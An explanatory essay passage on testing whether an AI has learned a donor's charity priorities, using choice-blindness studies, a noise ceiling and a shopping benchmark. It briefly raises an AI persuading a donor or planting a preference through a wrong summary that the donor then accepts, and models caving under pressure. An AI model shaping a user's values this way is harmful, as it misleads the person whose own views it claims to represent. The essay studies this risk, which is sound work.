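The finding that people agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers probably exaggerates their inconsistency. Each model used to compare a person with themselves was trained on a single session, while the models used to compare different people were trained on all of their sessions. Even the imaginary rule-follower's models disagreed 11 or 12% of the time, because 60 answers aren't enough to learn the rules exactly. But the comparison still gives a useful baseline for the donor's AI, which should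 predict the donor's choices better than another donor's model would.

### The most that any model can predict

A person's inconsistency limits how accurate a model of them can be. Suppose the donor has a stable judgement about each pair of charities, but each answer departs from it with probability e. The errors are independent and equally likely in either direction. Two answers to the same question then agree if both match the stable judgement or both depart from it:

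agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

Solving for e gives:

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

If the donor gives the same answer on 80% of repeated comparisons, e is about 0.11. A model that correctly predicted all of their stable judgements would therefore match only about 89% of their single answers, and no model can be expected to do better.

| Donor agrees with themselves | Each answer departs from the stable judgement | Most that a model can be expected to match |
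|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 95% |
| 80% | 11% | 89% |
| 70% | 18% | 82% |
| 60% | 28% | 72% |

Agreement of 80% is realistic for two answers from the same person to the same controversial pair. Boerstler and colleagues report a higher figure, 86 to 88%, because they compared each answer with the person's most common one, not with another single answer. Their averages and the spread between people imply roughly 80% when two single answers are compared.

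We should compare an accuracy score with this ceiling. A model that matches 80% of this donor's answers matches their stable judgement in about 89% of cases, and predicts their next answer as well as their own previous answer does. The reflective dialogue system's 68% is hard to interpret without knowing how often its users would have given the same answer twice.

The calculated ceiling depends on these assumptions. It will be too high if the donor remembers their first answer and repeats it, because they will seem more reliable than they are. It will also be too high if the errors cluster on hard questions. Suppose the donor always agrees with themselves on half of the pairs and does so 60% of the time on the rest. Their overall agreement is still 80%, but the ceiling falls to 86%. A donor who changed their mind on Wednesday hasn't made an error, so a model that learns of the change could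 beat the ceiling from then on.

### Noise or a change of mind

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in a larger kidney study of 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated pairs 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

Keswani and colleagues compared people whose answers and fitted models were both steady with people for whom both were unsteady. For small neural networks trained on one person's answers, error rates were about 16 percentage points higher in the unsteady group. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. Some of this gap must arise because unsteady answers limit how accurately any model can predict them, so it doesn't show that the models learned less about what those people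 valued.

For the unsteady group, errors also tended to increase with the number of questions since training, which is hard to explain as constant random noise. Among the steadier people, many relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered most to them, or they may have been tired. An AI should follow a change in someone's priorities and ignore the effects of tiredness, but Keswani and colleagues found that they couldn't distinguish the two from choices alone. They recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

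If the donor picks the nets one week and the food bank the next, the AI should ask what changed. If the donor has since read that the food bank lost its main funder, the AI has reason to update its recommendation, but if the donor doesn't remember choosing the nets, it has reason to ask again another day.

Checking whether a person's answer stays the same over time won't catch errors they make every time. A donor who always overlooks how much good each dollar does will give the same answer when asked again, and so will a donor whom the AI has persuaded.

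### Asking for approval

Showing the donor the result and asking whether they accept it can mislead, because people sometimes approve of views they have just rejected. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) found this when they surveyed 160 people in a park about morality. On a scale from 1 to 9, some people rated their agreement with general principles, and others rated their agreement with statements on current issues, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale.

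The researchers rigged the survey sheet to reverse some of people's answers. When people turned back to the first page, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. Someone who had strongly agreed that large-scale monitoring should be forbidden now appeared to have strongly agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed.

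Participants pointed out 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, including those they mentioned only when the researchers explained the trick. 69% accepted at least one reversal. Three independent raters read transcripts of the participants' explanations and judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once.

Some of these opinions were strong. The reversals that people missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale, and nearly a third of the reversals of the most extreme ratings went uncorrected. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing. Those who were politically active did better on current issues, however, so familiarity with a question may help people notice when their answer has been reversed.

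Wu ran a similar test that is closer to an AI developer's work. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot answers, then explained their choice on a page that sometimes showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. They failed to report 91% of the swaps. The weight a donor gives to nearness is probably more like these choices than like an opinion on government surveillance, since few people have ever had to defend such a weight.

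### Did people really fail to notice?

People who don't object when their choice is swapped for another may have noticed and said nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) asked 41 people to choose between photographs, swapped eight of each person's choices, and tracked their pupil size. People reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When later shown all the pairs and asked which choices had been swapped, they identified 84%, with few false alarms. They identified more than four fifths of the swaps they hadn't reported, and their pupils had tended to widen at those too.

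Some participants assumed they had pressed the wrong key. Of the ten people who never objected during the experiment, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of it.

This is good evidence that people can be aware without saying so, but it comes from a study of pictures that people saw for several seconds, not of moral views. Hall and colleagues also asked participants afterwards whether they had suspected anything, and very few of those who had rated current issues said they had. But they didn't run a memory test, so they may still have overestimated how many people were unaware.

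When the donor says nothing, the AI can't tell whether they missed an error or noticed it and kept quiet. The difference matters because a donor who noticed the error may mention it if the AI asks. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people reported 19% of the swaps immediately and 61% counting later reports. Warning people beforehand helped them notice sooner but not more often, so a general warning to "check this carefully" may not be enough.

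Asking how confident the donor is could help too. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, reversed people's political answers in an online survey before an Argentine election. People left 55% of the reversed answers unchanged, but were less confident in them than in their real answers. Part of that drop may be because the researchers moved each reversed answer only slightly past the midpoint, and people may feel less sure of any answer that close to neutral.

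The researchers then told people that their answers put them closer to the candidate they opposed. About 5% changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% in a control group, but the difference could be due to chance. A person can therefore approve a false account of their views without acting on it. This is one reason to test the donor's choices as well as their approval.

### How much an approval is worth

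Suppose the AI is 70% sure that it has placed the donor on the correct side of two sevenths. It summarises the donor's view and asks whether the summary is right. If the donor approves 95% of correct summaries and half of incorrect ones, their approval raises the AI's confidence to 82%. If they approve 91% of incorrect summaries, as in Wu's experiment, it rises only to 71%, so the question is hardly worth asking.

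An objection is stronger evidence than approval. With the first set of figures, an objection would cut the AI's confidence from 70% to 19%. So asking for the donor's approval is still useful because it lets them veto the result, but their approval is weak evidence that the result is their own.

A wrong summary can also spoil later tests. Wu cites experiments in which people were handed an option they hadn't chosen, accepted it as their own choice, and then made later choices that fitted it. If the AI wrongly tells the donor that they care most about nearness, and they agree, a retest the following week may seem to confirm the mistake. The AI should therefore finish its retests before it shows the donor a summary.

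Replacing the donor with a language model wouldn't solve the problem. Wu tested 15 models, none of them recent now, and nine almost always objected when told they had made the opposite choice. But when explicitly pressured to change a choice, the models typically gave in about nine times out of ten.

### Choosing without help

The AI can give the donor several options and let them choose alone, instead of asking whether a recommendation looks right. This tests whether the donor has learned enough to apply their own criteria.

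Saracay and colleagues built their shopping benchmark around this idea. Each simulated user has a hidden target item and is at first aware of only a few of the preferences that would identify it. The AI talks to the user for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The user then picks one, relying only on the AI's report and the preferences they are aware of by then. The benchmark's measure, team accuracy, counts a success only if the user picks the target.

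When Claude Sonnet 4.6 received all the preferences at the start, it found the right item 94.3% of the time. But after five turns of conversation with users who had not yet formed most of their preferences, its team accuracy was 27.6%. No model exceeded 56% in any of the three product areas.

| Model | Target among the five clothing items | User picked it: clothing | User picked it: films | User picked it: books |
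|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49% | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32% | 26% | 23% | 8% |

Newer models have replaced most of these, so the exact figures are out of date. The gap between the first two columns is more interesting because it reflects cases where the AI had found the right item but the user couldn't recognise it. Sometimes the report left out or misdescribed a feature, and sometimes the user had never learned that the feature mattered. When Saracay and colleagues gave users complete descriptions and all of their preferences, users chose the target more often than the AI had ranked it first.

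They also replaced the AI's descriptions of items during the conversation with complete ones. With GPT-4.1 mini, the share of preferences that users became aware of rose from 44% to 61%, and team accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. The donor's AI could similarly describe a charity on all four criteria whenever it mentions one.

### The hidden target

Measuring team accuracy requires a correct answer, which Saracay and colleagues took from shopping and rating records. The correct answer was the last item a real person had bought or rated highly, and the benchmark treats every feature of that item as something the person wanted. Someone who bought a blue jumper because it was the only one in their size therefore counts as preferring blue.

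The donor has no such target. A donor who reaches Profile 1 and one who reaches Profile 2 could both have reasoned well, but the benchmark would have to score one of them as wrong.

The benchmark also can't detect an AI that gives people new values, because any preference a simulated user becomes aware of matches the target. A real donor might come to value something quite different. The benchmark is a good test of whether an AI explains the options well enough for someone to choose between them, but it doesn't test whether the preference is their own. It still goes further than the 25-person sweater study, which checked only whether people could state a preference.

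We can keep the unaided choice without the target. The AI records which charity ranks highest under the donor's weights, lets the donor choose alone, and compares the two. If they differ, either the weights are wrong or the donor doesn't yet know how to use them, and the AI should ask which.

### A test plan for the donor

The donor could do all of this in three short sessions before giving away most of the money.

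1. In the first session, the AI asks the donor to compare 20 pairs of invented charities that it hasn't used to learn the weights. It records its predictions beforehand. At least half of the pairs should be ones on which Profiles 1 and 2 disagree.
2. A week later, the AI repeats the 20 pairs in a different order and asks the donor to explain any answer that has changed. It then calculates the ceiling.
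3. In the third session, the donor sees five real charities they haven't considered before, with full descriptions on all four criteria but no ranking, and chooses one alone.
4. The donor writes down which criterion matters most to them and why. The AI then shows them two summaries of their view, one with a weight for nearness below two sevenths and one with a weight above it. It says openly that only one matches what it has learned, and asks which is theirs, how sure they are and what is wrong with the other.

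The last step makes it harder to approve a summary just because it sounds reasonable. A donor who can't tell the two apart probably hasn't decided how much nearness matters, and the AI should record that instead of a number.

Twenty pairs give only a rough estimate of the ceiling. If the donor repeats 16 of their 20 answers, their true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 58 to 92%, which puts the ceiling between about 70 and 96%. An AI that predicts 17 answers correctly may be doing as well as possible or may have room to improve. The donor's reasons for changing an answer will probably be more useful than the score.

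A donor could pass every step after any of the three conversations in the previous section, and one donor's answers can't show what a different conversation would have led them to choose.

A service with many donors can measure how the order of its questions affects their choices. Suppose it randomly assigns 500 donors to be asked about nearness first and another 500 to be asked about effect per dollar first. If 58% of the first group and 45% of the second choose the food bank, the order determined the choice for at least 13% of donors. The service can't tell which donors those were, but it can change its questions and see whether the gap shrinks.
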